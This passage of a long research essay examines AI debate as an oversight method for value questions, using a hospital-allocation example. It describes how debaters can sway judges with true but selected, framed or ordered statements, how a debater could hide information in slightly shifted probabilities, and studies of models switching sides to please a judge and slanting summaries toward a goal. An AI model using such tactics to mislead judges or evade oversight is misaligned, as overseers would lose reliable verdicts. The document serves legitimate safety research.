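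Under the definition in doubly-efficient debate, a procedure that asks one person at random has no correct answer here, because the 52% chance that the person prefers plan B lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If the designer instead has M poll 2,401 people and take the majority, plan B wins about 97.5% of the time and becomes the correct answer, although nobody's opinion has changed. The poll's result is also sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If each person's chance of preferring plan B fell from 51% to 49%, the chance of a majority for it would drop from about 84% to 16%, so the honest debater's forecasts would have to be extremely accurate.

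Debaters could instead argue about how people's judgments split. If Alice says that 52% of people would prefer plan B and Bob says 60%, 2,400 judgments will almost certainly show that Bob is wrong. Honesty keeps its usual advantage here because the dispute is factual. But the hospital can afford only one plan, and it still has to decide whether a 52% majority is a good enough reason to choose plan B.

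### When the order of reflection matters

So far, each judge has had one considered judgment. She might have more than one if the result depends on the order in which she thinks about things. The hospital judge's past decisions conflict, since she put the worst-off first for ambulances but not for parking charges. Here are two ways her reflection could go:

| | Ambulances first | Parking first |
|---|---|---|
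| Principle she adopts | The worst-off count double | Everyone counts equally |
| Case that doesn't fit | Parking charges | Ambulances |
| How she explains it | Parking is too minor for priority to matter | Emergencies are special because a delay can kill |
| Verdict on the waiting list | Plan B | Plan A |

In both orders, she considers the same facts and both earlier decisions, and she ends with consistent views that she has no reason to revise. Neither order is unfair. If both results are stable, then neither "she would prefer plan A after full reflection" nor the same claim about plan B has a definite truth value. The original difficulty returns, because a debater can win by getting the judge to think first about the case that helps its side more.

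M avoids this problem only because it is a fixed list of instructions. Its author has chosen the order of the cases, and so may have chosen the verdict too. M could shuffle the cases instead. But if half the orders led to plan A and half to plan B, M would output yes half the time, and the theory would again give no correct answer.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that reflection can't always tell us what to value. He says people can't forever aim to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. On that view, the hospital judge is partly deciding what kind of person to be when she chooses a weight, and there may be no settled version of her for the debaters to describe.

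Wei Dai, who has written about how people make progress in philosophy, raised a related worry in comments on a 2025 post about debate by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He thinks human philosophy is path dependent because people tend to accept wrong arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He cites the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and adds that analytic philosophers also disagree strongly among themselves and seldom change one another's minds. He hopes people left to themselves still make progress over time, but he doubts the process could withstand much outside pressure, and debaters trained to win would apply a great deal of it.

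Under a stricter definition, plan B would be better for the judge only if every fair order of considering the cases led her to prefer it. An honest debater could then refute an overconfident claim by taking her through the cases in another fair order and showing that she reaches a different conclusion. But many disputes would have no winner, and the debaters might disagree about which orders were fair.

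Another commenter on the same post separates questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The commenter puts ethics in the second group, and treats the worry that people might choose the wrong kind of moral deliberation as serious but separate from making debate work. If that is right, considered judgment can't preserve honesty's advantage for most moral questions, because the honest side has nothing to be right about until the deliberation is over.

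### Systematic human error

Even if each judge has a single considered judgment, judges might all depart from theirs in the same direction (systematic human error), for instance because one patient's story moves people more than statistics about thousands.

The UK AISI post presents the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which outlines the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system trained by debate was safe. An AI model that imitates human judges decides the debates. The sketch therefore requires that people's judgments have limited systematic error and that the imitation add little more.

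Developers could look for evidence on the first requirement by running trial debates. In mathematics, they could compare people's verdicts with the right answers, although people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly elsewhere. On questions without an answer key, they could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but this would miss any biases that nobody knows about. It is also unclear how much error is acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure, even though the sketch leaves out value judgments and covers only AI research, where UK AISI expects less moral and emotional bias.

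One weakness described in the sketch would be especially serious in a debate about values. A debater might define a word differently in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only one part at a time would not notice. In one part of the hospital debate, "fair" could mean giving everyone the same improvement, while in another it could mean putting the worst-off first. Judges might accept both parts, each for a good reason, and approve a conclusion that doesn't follow. Rules that let the opponent question separate copies of the debater can expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate, which the sketch uses, has no such rule.

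*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε (epsilon), of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Before they begin, Bob chooses a set of questions no larger than that fraction. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

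If ε is 1%, Bob can overrule people on 100 out of every 10,000 questions. An argument that depends on one disputed answer will fail because Bob will overrule that answer, but an argument with enough independent support can survive. Irving states that with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would withstand errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

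Whether people are rarely wrong depends on which questions are counted. They might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet and wrong about nearly all the questions on which debates end, because debaters look for whatever wins and may keep steering towards the other 1%. In the hospital debate, the judge may be reliable about almost everything except whether the worst-off should count 1.1 or 1.3 times as much, which is the question the debaters will reach. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions the trained debaters raise, but may not know which questions people normally meet. For either set of questions, the claim that people are rarely wrong remains an assumption.

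In practice, Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to overrule each answer as it comes up. The judge can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. However, Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

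In the comments, Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's verdicts. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes use larger teams, more expertise and more time to get better answers, and see how often those differed from the ordinary ones. Or they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He in effect called the second option "not amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the system useful and not by what is safe.

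For value questions, the first option amounts to comparing quick judgments with more considered ones. It would catch only the errors that people correct when they think for longer. If the order in which people consider things affects their conclusions, two careful teams might also disagree without either being wrong.

Dai also asked which arguments could survive Bob's veto. The answers that matter in a dispute may be a tiny fraction of all the answers people could give, so Bob could overrule every one that matters if he can choose his set after hearing the question. In a dispute that depends on a single weight, Alice could never prove that plan B was better. If the debaters swapped roles, nobody could prove that plan A was better either. That may be the correct result for a question on which people can't trust their own judgment, but it doesn't help the hospital choose between the plans.

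The two men disagreed more deeply about philosophy. Dai feared that debates would confront people with questions unlike any they had considered. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow, and in the meantime they may answer in confusion or fall for something that works on them like a jailbreak. Irving broadly shared the concern. He hoped to design rules under which the system reports uncertainty when its questions become too unfamiliar. He also suggested turning parts of a subject into formal theories, so that fewer steps would depend on human judgment.

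Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory of a philosophical subject is right. His examples were decision theory and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, where proposals looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. Irving compared these proposals to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a wide range. Dai replied that we can't say exactly where the philosophical theories work, and that an AI system that answered every physics question with Newtonian physics would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

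Irving's response suggests a more modest role for honesty, which is to show people where their current theory is untested. AI systems may discover a better theory that people can't verify. But people can still know where they have tested the old one, so an honest debater could show that a question lies outside that range and that the old theory doesn't settle it. In the hospital example, Alice might be unable to prove that the right weight is 1.15 but able to prove that the judge has never tested her principle on a case like this one. The judge would then know not to trust her own verdict, but not which verdict is right. Irving accepts that this would limit what people could use AI systems for, and that it would be tolerable only if success doesn't require perfect answers.

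Dai thought decision theory was in a far more confusing state than the comparison with physics implied. The comparison is weaker still for moral weights. Physicists found the limits of Newton's theory through measurements that contradicted it, but the judge's weight can be checked only against other human judgments, which may contain the same error.

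## How a debater can win with true statements only

If the judge can check her weight on the worst-off only against other human judgments, the way the debaters describe the two hospital plans may be enough to change it. Suppose she has no settled view, and her weight depends on which of two descriptions she heard last:

- Alice says that under plan B, four patients out of five will wait six days longer than under plan A. The judge thinks of all those people and counts everyone equally (a weight of 1.0).
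- Bob says that under plan B, the worst-off patients will get treatment 20 days sooner than under plan A. The judge thinks of them and raises the weight to 1.5.

Both descriptions are true, and neither debater has argued better than the other. Plan B needs a weight above 1.2 to win, so plan A wins if Alice speaks last and plan B wins if Bob does.

A swing from 1.0 to 1.5 is small compared with the differences between surveys. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* cites an Australian study in which people valued health gains for the poorest fifth five times as much as gains for the richest fifth. It also cites a review of American studies in which no more than a quarter of people gave priority to disadvantaged groups. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show that one person's weight moves. But participants in an experiment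 reported in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* did generally agree with both of the principles that Alice and Bob rely on, doing the most good overall and putting the worst-off first.

### Selection, description and order

A debater can sway the judge without saying anything false by choosing which considerations to raise. Even a judge who has every fact may think mainly about the ones the debaters discuss.

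She might try to protect herself by remembering that advocates are selective. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on an area of economics called Bayesian persuasion, which shows that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when they fully expect it. For example, suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a new clinic is good value, and will approve it if the chance reaches 50%. An advocate designs a trial that a good clinic always passes and a bad one passes three times out of seven. The clinic then passes 60% of the time:

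0.3 + (0.7 × 3/7) = 0.6

Half of the clinics that pass are good, so the judge approves every clinic that passes. Without the trial, she would have approved none. She knows exactly how the advocate designed the trial, and the advocate reports the result truthfully. The strategy works only if the advocate has to commit to the design in advance, and it fails if an opponent can run a stricter trial.

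A debater can also choose how to describe a consideration to the judge. Under plan B, most patients would wait six days longer than under plan A but four days less than they do today. Alice will compare plan B with plan A, and Bob will compare it with the current situation.

Finally, a debater can choose the order in which the judge considers the issues. The judge who thought about ambulances before parking charges reached a different verdict than she would have if she had thought about parking charges first.

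People who argue about questions with a right answer seldom mislead with true statements alone. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, persuaders made misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. When they misled, they usually lied as well. In a dispute about values, there may be nothing useful to lie about, so the mix of lies and misleading truths would probably be different. The raters who labeled these conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. A rule against misleading the judge would therefore be harder to enforce than a rule against lying.

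### When the verdict is right but the debate is not safe

By choosing among true statements, a debater can influence a judge's other beliefs even when the debate reaches the correct verdict. Holland and colleagues distinguish honesty, which concerns the claim under debate, from safety, which concerns every effect the debate has on the judge. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and wins. The debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks winning evidence that points to maintenance. The judge gives the right answer but also forms an opinion about the cause of the damage, which nobody asked her to decide.

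They model a debater with two aims as maximizing

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success at the task (here, winning the debate), Ψ measures success at the second aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about the second aim. The debater considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above some acceptable level. If just one strategy could win, it would have no room to pursue anything else. The danger arises when many strategies win about equally often.

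Holland and colleagues use the doubly-efficient protocol to show how much room there can be. In this protocol, Alice states a probability for each step of a long procedure and Bob can challenge it. Suppose Alice wants the record of the debate to reveal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. She estimates each probability properly, then adds a small amount, Δ, if the answer is yes and subtracts it if the answer is no. Bob's own estimates contain random errors, so he can't treat every small discrepancy as cheating. When the procedure's sensitivity, K, is 1, Alice can shift her numbers by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Against an honest Bob, this shift changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point.

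One shifted number carries almost no information, but over T rounds the information in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal. With a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out a constant. No conversation lasts that long, but the protocol is meant for procedures that may have a billion steps.

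The remedy is to let Bob challenge a pattern of numbers as well as a single number. Honest errors fall on both sides of the true value and mostly cancel over many rounds, but Alice's shifts all go the same way. Suppose Bob can ask the judge to check the average error over the last W rounds. Then a debater whose numbers are shifted in one direction by an average of 1/(150√W) or more wins at most once in 150 debates, while one who reports her estimates unaltered still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true. A window of 256 rounds catches a shift of 1/2,400. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more to check.

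Holland and colleagues say that this limits the strategy they studied, but that a debate could still reveal something else. For example, a debater could shift her numbers up in odd rounds and down in even ones, and the average would show no lean.

The theorem is about how much information a record discloses. It doesn't show that the judge notices the information or changes her mind, and it isn't about value disputes. But its starting point applies to them too. If the rules accept many different winning arguments, debaters can use that freedom for other purposes, and choices too small to challenge one at a time can add up. Debaters in the hospital debate have even more freedom, because their choice of description can decide the verdict.

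The remedy works less well for the hospital plans. Bob can measure Alice's lean when she gives a number, because human raters can supply the number she should have given. He has no comparable way to measure how far her description of the plans leans, because nobody has an agreed neutral description of them.

### Framing and order effects among philosophers

Psychologists have tested whether wording and order change moral judgments, and some of the most relevant evidence comes from philosophers. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

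Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless the authorities acted. Program A would save 200 of them for certain. Program B had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so program A meant 600 deaths. A second story, about a nuclear accident, followed the same pattern.

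Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first story they read gave the number of people saved, and 79% chose it when the story gave the number of deaths. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who said they were familiar with this kind of framing effect, or even expert in it, were no less affected by it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took almost twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much. This is a problem for the reply that appeals to considered judgment, which assumes that time, knowledge and awareness of bias improve a judge's verdict. Still, 15 seconds isn't much time to reflect, and the participants never saw the other description of the same case.

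One researcher has suggested that the participants may have been reasonable, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 will die" that at least 600 will die. The two wordings would then describe different options. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the effect should then have been just as large in the second story participants read, but it was smaller. They accept that there could be another rational explanation.

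Presenting the same cases in a different order also affected participants' judgments. In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Somebody saves them either by switching it to a sidetrack, where it kills one person, or by pushing a hiker in front of it. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The switch averaged 3.2 when it came first, but 4.2 when it came after the push or after a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor. The push's average rating hardly changed, at 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. When participants read about the switch first, 24% rated the switch and the push as equally bad, compared with 45% when they read about the push first.

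Specialists in ethics were no more consistent than other philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies confirmed these order effects among philosophers.

The evidence that order also changes people's principles is less clear. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine's endorsement rate was 62% in one group and 46% in the other. In the 2015 study, the rates were 62% and 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A debater might therefore find it harder to change a judge's principles than her verdict on one case, but needs only the verdict to win.

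Framing may have less influence when people judge whether a claim is true. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgments of factual claims, in which wording changed how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. In the disease story, every statement was true, but the wording changed what people chose.

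### What AI systems do with a fixed set of facts

Language models change the wording and order of facts to suit a goal, even without being told to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 decisions. For each decision, every model received the same six facts, three in favor and three against. It wrote a neutral summary, then another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to buy a financial product.

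Even when the models had a goal, they included about 99% of the facts on each side. But they moved favorable facts earlier, raising the share of pairs in which a favorable fact came before an unfavorable one by about 11 percentage points on average. Their wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations. For instance, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not consistently more neutral. In legal scenarios, however, most models showed almost no distortion, which suggests that the tendency depends on the kind of writing a model treats the task as calling for.

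These scores measure the models' writing, not readers' decisions, but they suggest that an opponent who looks only for missing facts would find very little to object to.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an LLM changes people's moral views. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Each of 124 people discussed the same 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions. The two groups had similar moral views beforehand. Afterwards, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards following rules, by 0.90 standard deviations, and those who had talked to the other version leaned more towards judging by consequences, by 0.98. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Because both groups discussed the same dilemmas, the difference came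 from the considerations each version raised.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination. The rule-based version strengthened people's inclination to follow rules, which in turn made them less willing to vote for any of the policies. The version that reasoned from consequences had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

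A single counterargument can also reverse a person's verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants changed their answer about switching the track after reading a model's counterargument, and 37% changed their answer about the push. The study didn't compare these with counterarguments from people, so it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than a person.

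### AI persuaders against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI moved it.

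| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, were paid for their preparation time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

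The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

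The number of *accurate* claims was a weaker predictor, and people could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. An opponent in a debate could expose the false claims. But if a long list of claims is persuasive whether or not the claims are true, a long list of true ones should work too, and the opponent would have no false claims to expose. The experiments don't show why more claims persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

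When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The decline is reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so for AI debate, where the judge gives her verdict as soon as the arguments end.

### When two descriptions cancel out

None of these experiments had two advocates arguing before the same judge. In a debate, if Alice leaves something out, Bob can mention it, and if she describes a plan in a slanted way, he can describe it differently. If the debaters are equally skilled, their effects on the judge might cancel out.

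Whether they do depends on how the judge combines what she hears. In the hospital example, only the last description counted, but that was an assumption. Suppose instead that her final weight is a mixture of 1.0 from Alice's description and 1.5 from Bob's, and that the first and last descriptions can have different amounts of influence:

| Influence of the last description | Weight if Alice speaks last | Weight if Bob speaks last | Winner |
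|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 | Whoever speaks last |
| 70% | 1.15 | 1.35 | Whoever speaks last |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Bob |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.1 | Whoever speaks first |

Running the debate a second time with the speakers in the opposite order would expose the problem in every row except the third. In that row Bob wins both times, because the midpoint of 1.25 is above 1.2. If his description had been slightly less moving and raised the weight only to 1.3, the midpoint would have been 1.15 and Alice would have won both times. So even when order effects cancel, the result can depend on which description is more vivid, and that may not be the one with better reasons behind it.

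The studies of philosophers don't support a general rule that the last speaker wins. Participants who had already read a story with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split, so the earlier wording still had some influence. People may have weighed both descriptions, or some may have stuck with their first answer while others followed the latest wording. In the trolley cases, reading about the push changed people's view of the switch much more than the reverse, which fits the idea that a more vivid case wins.

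An opponent can do most when the rival descriptions state the same figures in different ways. For every 100 patients, plan B saves the 20 worst-off a total of 400 more days than plan A and costs the other 80 a total of 480. That is 20 days gained for each patient like Bob and six lost for each patient like Alice. Either debater can show the judge that if she accepts plan B under one description and rejects it under the other, she is giving conflicting answers to the same question. The judge can check this by multiplication, so an honest debater can expose something close to a lie. As with her earlier decision about ambulances, she still has to choose which answer to give up.

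Other accurate descriptions cannot be converted into each other by calculation. For example, Alice might call plan A "equal treatment" and Bob might call plan B "help for those who need it most".

Length limits stop a debater from winning through volume, as the AI persuaders may have done. But a debater with room for only three points has to leave out more, and an opponent under the same limit has less room to correct the omissions.

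A debater can also lose by being fair. Suppose the judge gives equal influence to every description she hears. If Alice and Bob each give only their own, the judge's weight is 1.25 and Bob wins. If Bob thinks this would be misleading and gives both descriptions, while Alice still gives only hers, the judge hears 1.0 twice and 1.5 once. Her weight falls to about 1.17, and Bob loses. He could complain that Alice never mentioned the worst-off, and the judge could punish Alice for it, as Irving and colleagues suggest for misleading behavior. But Alice can reply that she had no need to mention them because Bob already had.

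## Experiments with AI debaters on moral and contested questions

Researchers who run debates on moral questions can't report how often the judge was right, because they have no answer key. They can measure who wins, which side wins and how stable the verdicts are. Three studies from 2025 did this with AI systems. In one, Carro and colleagues found that debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. This might be a form of honesty's advantage, but the judge may already have agreed with those debaters.

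### Measuring debates without an answer key

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the two hospital plans many times and regularly swap sides. Plan B wins 90% of the time when Alice defends it and 70% of the time when Bob does. When Alice defends plan A, she therefore wins 30% of the time. The experimenters can average these results in two ways:

Plan B's win rate: (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%

Alice's win rate: (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%

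The judge leans strongly towards plan B, and Alice is somewhat more persuasive than Bob. An experimenter who had only seen Alice defend plan B would have put her win rate at 90%. But neither average shows whether plan B is better.

Experimenters can also ask the judge for a verdict after every turn, as Irving and colleagues suggested, although the judge may settle on the wrong answer.

Another option is to compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests this as a way to find good judges, but adds that researchers would need an answer key to know whether it works. A simple calculation shows why. If 25 judges decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 15%. Both panels typically split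 about 60 to 40, so researchers can't tell from the level of agreement which panel is more accurate.

Letting the judges talk to each other may not help. On factual questions, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that in panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong, even when the judges who were right were more confident. In diverse panels, a minority that was wrong gave up its answer more often. The experimenters could tell these two patterns apart only because they knew the correct answers.

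Some moral questions have partly known answers. In the hiring experiment that Irving and Askell propose, the known part is that a candidate's name shouldn't matter. Experimenters could show judges the same résumé under two names and count how often the decision changes. Suppose it changes for 12% of résumés when judges decide alone. A drop to 5% after a short debate would mean the debate had reduced the bias, while a rise to 20% would mean it had made the bias worse. The test could even catch a debater who never says anything openly racist. Irving and Askell worry that an AI system might learn to use coded racial language because it makes policy arguments more convincing. If such language worked better against candidates with certain names, swapping the names would reveal the difference.

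A judge who rejects every candidate would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't prove that her decisions are good. The employers in the original hiring study didn't know they were in an experiment, but people judging a debate would, and they might hide a bias they would act on at work.

Irving and Askell suggest a similar experiment with choices between gambles, where psychologists have identified many biases that debate might reduce. But simple gambles may not make useful debates, because a short calculation could prove the answer and leave a dishonest debater with little to say.

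Swapping the order of the speakers in the hospital debate is another partial test. It can show that the verdict is unreliable, but not which plan is better.

### A test of sincerity

Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether believing a position makes an AI system better at defending it. They began with 300 questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass, and 50 were contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

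Before any debate, the researchers measured the beliefs of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

In this experiment, a model's "belief" is an answer it gives consistently. Carro and colleagues call this a relatively weak way to measure beliefs, but researchers have no agreed alternative. Dropping the questions on which models wavered probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas. Some of the remaining questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or a personal trainer should lie about his certifications, have an obvious conventional answer.

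Next, the researchers asked the models which side they wanted to defend. They gave each model a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's own belief. If a model put professional duty above retribution, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. All four models often chose the side they thought this judge would like over the one they had previously said they believed. Without a description, they rarely went against their beliefs. The two OpenAI models switched sides more often when they expected an opponent, and the other two when they expected to argue alone.

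When debaters choose their own answers, both may therefore choose the one that suits the judge, who will then hear no case against her own opinion. These models switched without any training to win debates, given only a description of the judge and an instruction to persuade.

The judge in the debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The researchers did not show it the description and told it to be objective. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and was not allowed to concede. The researchers used two formats:

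- In *simultaneous* debates, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing. Every pair of models argued each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders. This produced 3,480 verdicts.
- In *sequential* debates, the second debater could read the first debater's latest turn before replying.

### Who won the debates

The strongest debater was o3. In simultaneous debates, it won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other pairs, the better debater won between 56% and 63% of the time.

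To study sincerity, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two players, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it. They gave each player a rating on the Elo scale, which chess organizations use to rank players. On this scale, a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of about 64%:

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In sequential debates, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while GPT-4o did much worse when it argued against its beliefs. Models also did better in consultancy when they argued for their beliefs.

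Speaking second was an advantage too. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so a judge indifferent to speaking order would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than that. The judge may have been responding to objections that really did stand unanswered, rather than showing pure bias, because the second speaker has an extra chance to attack and nobody answers the last turn. Either way, the verdict depended on speaking order, which has nothing to do with which side is right. Carro and several of the same colleagues avoided the problem in their 2026 study by using only simultaneous debates.

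Another weakness of the sequential format was that the models chose their own sides, so two models that preferred opposite sides never swapped. One model could win twice because its side was easier to defend. The simultaneous debates are therefore better evidence about the debaters.

The researchers had GPT-5-chat rate pairs of single arguments, in which another model argued for and against its own belief on the same question. The most puzzling result is that GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters won more often when arguing for their beliefs.

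### Whether sincerity explains the wins

Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support the central claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But the judge's own opinions could explain much of this pattern. When the judge decided the same question repeatedly, it usually chose the same side, whichever model was defending it. The last column of the table shows how often a judge that decided by coin toss would match its own most common verdict. These figures are above 50% because one side usually gets more than half of the tosses by chance.

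| Format | Verdicts per question | Verdicts for the judge's usual side | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role in this. If so, those beliefs could also have produced the apparent advantage of sincerity. If a judge ignored the debate and always voted for its own opinion, and both debaters shared that opinion on 80% of the questions, the debater arguing for what they both believed would win 80% of the time. Sincerity would seem to be a large advantage even though the arguments made no difference.

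Swapping the debaters stops one model from always getting the popular side, but it doesn't remove this problem, because whoever defends that side will still usually be the one who believes in it.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs. The debaters seem to have agreed with each other on a lot. For instance, they put the law first whenever obeying it conflicted with keeping a promise. Most language models would presumably also agree that judges shouldn't take bribes. But Carro and colleagues did not ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for its opinion before the debates, and neither their main analysis nor their appendix adjusts for that opinion.

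The quality ratings also fit this explanation. If sincere debaters won because they argued better, we would expect GPT-5-chat to prefer their arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which can seem better, though they aren't sure this applies to AI. A debater may also need more evidence to defend an unpopular position. The ratings aren't conclusive, because GPT-5-chat compared single arguments outside the debate and may have used different criteria from the judge.

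A more favorable possibility for debate is that one side often had the better case. Carro and colleagues accept that some positions are easier to defend, especially when a dilemma is not very ambiguous. The same good reasons might have led the debaters to believe the better-supported side and the judge to choose it. Debaters arguing for what they believed would then have won because their reasons were better, not because they were sincere.

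To separate these explanations, researchers could look for questions on which two debaters disagree. Suppose o3 thinks the teacher should report the student and GPT-4o thinks he shouldn't. Since o3 is the better debater, it will probably do better than GPT-4o on either side. If sincerity helps, o3's lead should be larger when each argues for reporting than when each argues against it. The popularity of reporting can't explain such a difference, because the comparison is always between two models defending the same side.

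Researchers could also record the judge's opinion before the debate and see whether sincere debaters change it more often than insincere ones. Carro and colleagues recommend this for future work. Their 2026 study did ask its 507 human judges for an answer beforehand, but the questions were factual and the debaters had to defend assigned answers.

The published debate prompts also complicate the result, because they describe to both debaters an imaginary judge who disagrees with the belief of the model being tested. A model arguing against its own belief might therefore have appealed to a desire for revenge that Claude 3.5 Haiku, the actual judge, didn't have. Such arguments could have failed because they were written for a different judge, not because they were insincere.

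Even if sincerity did help these models, training them to win debates might remove the advantage. Their developers had fine-tuned them to be honest, among other things, but they had no practice at winning debates. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that people find lying easier with practice. Irving and Askell warned that in this kind of experiment, honest debaters might beat unpracticed liars and still lose to practiced ones. They wanted researchers to ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which requires debaters who have tried hard to find a winning strategy.

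The study also had no human judges, which Carro and colleagues list as a limitation. A single AI judge has one set of opinions, while people differ widely on moral questions. If the judge's opinion decides most debates, results with human judges could depend on who takes part.

### Questions on which people are split

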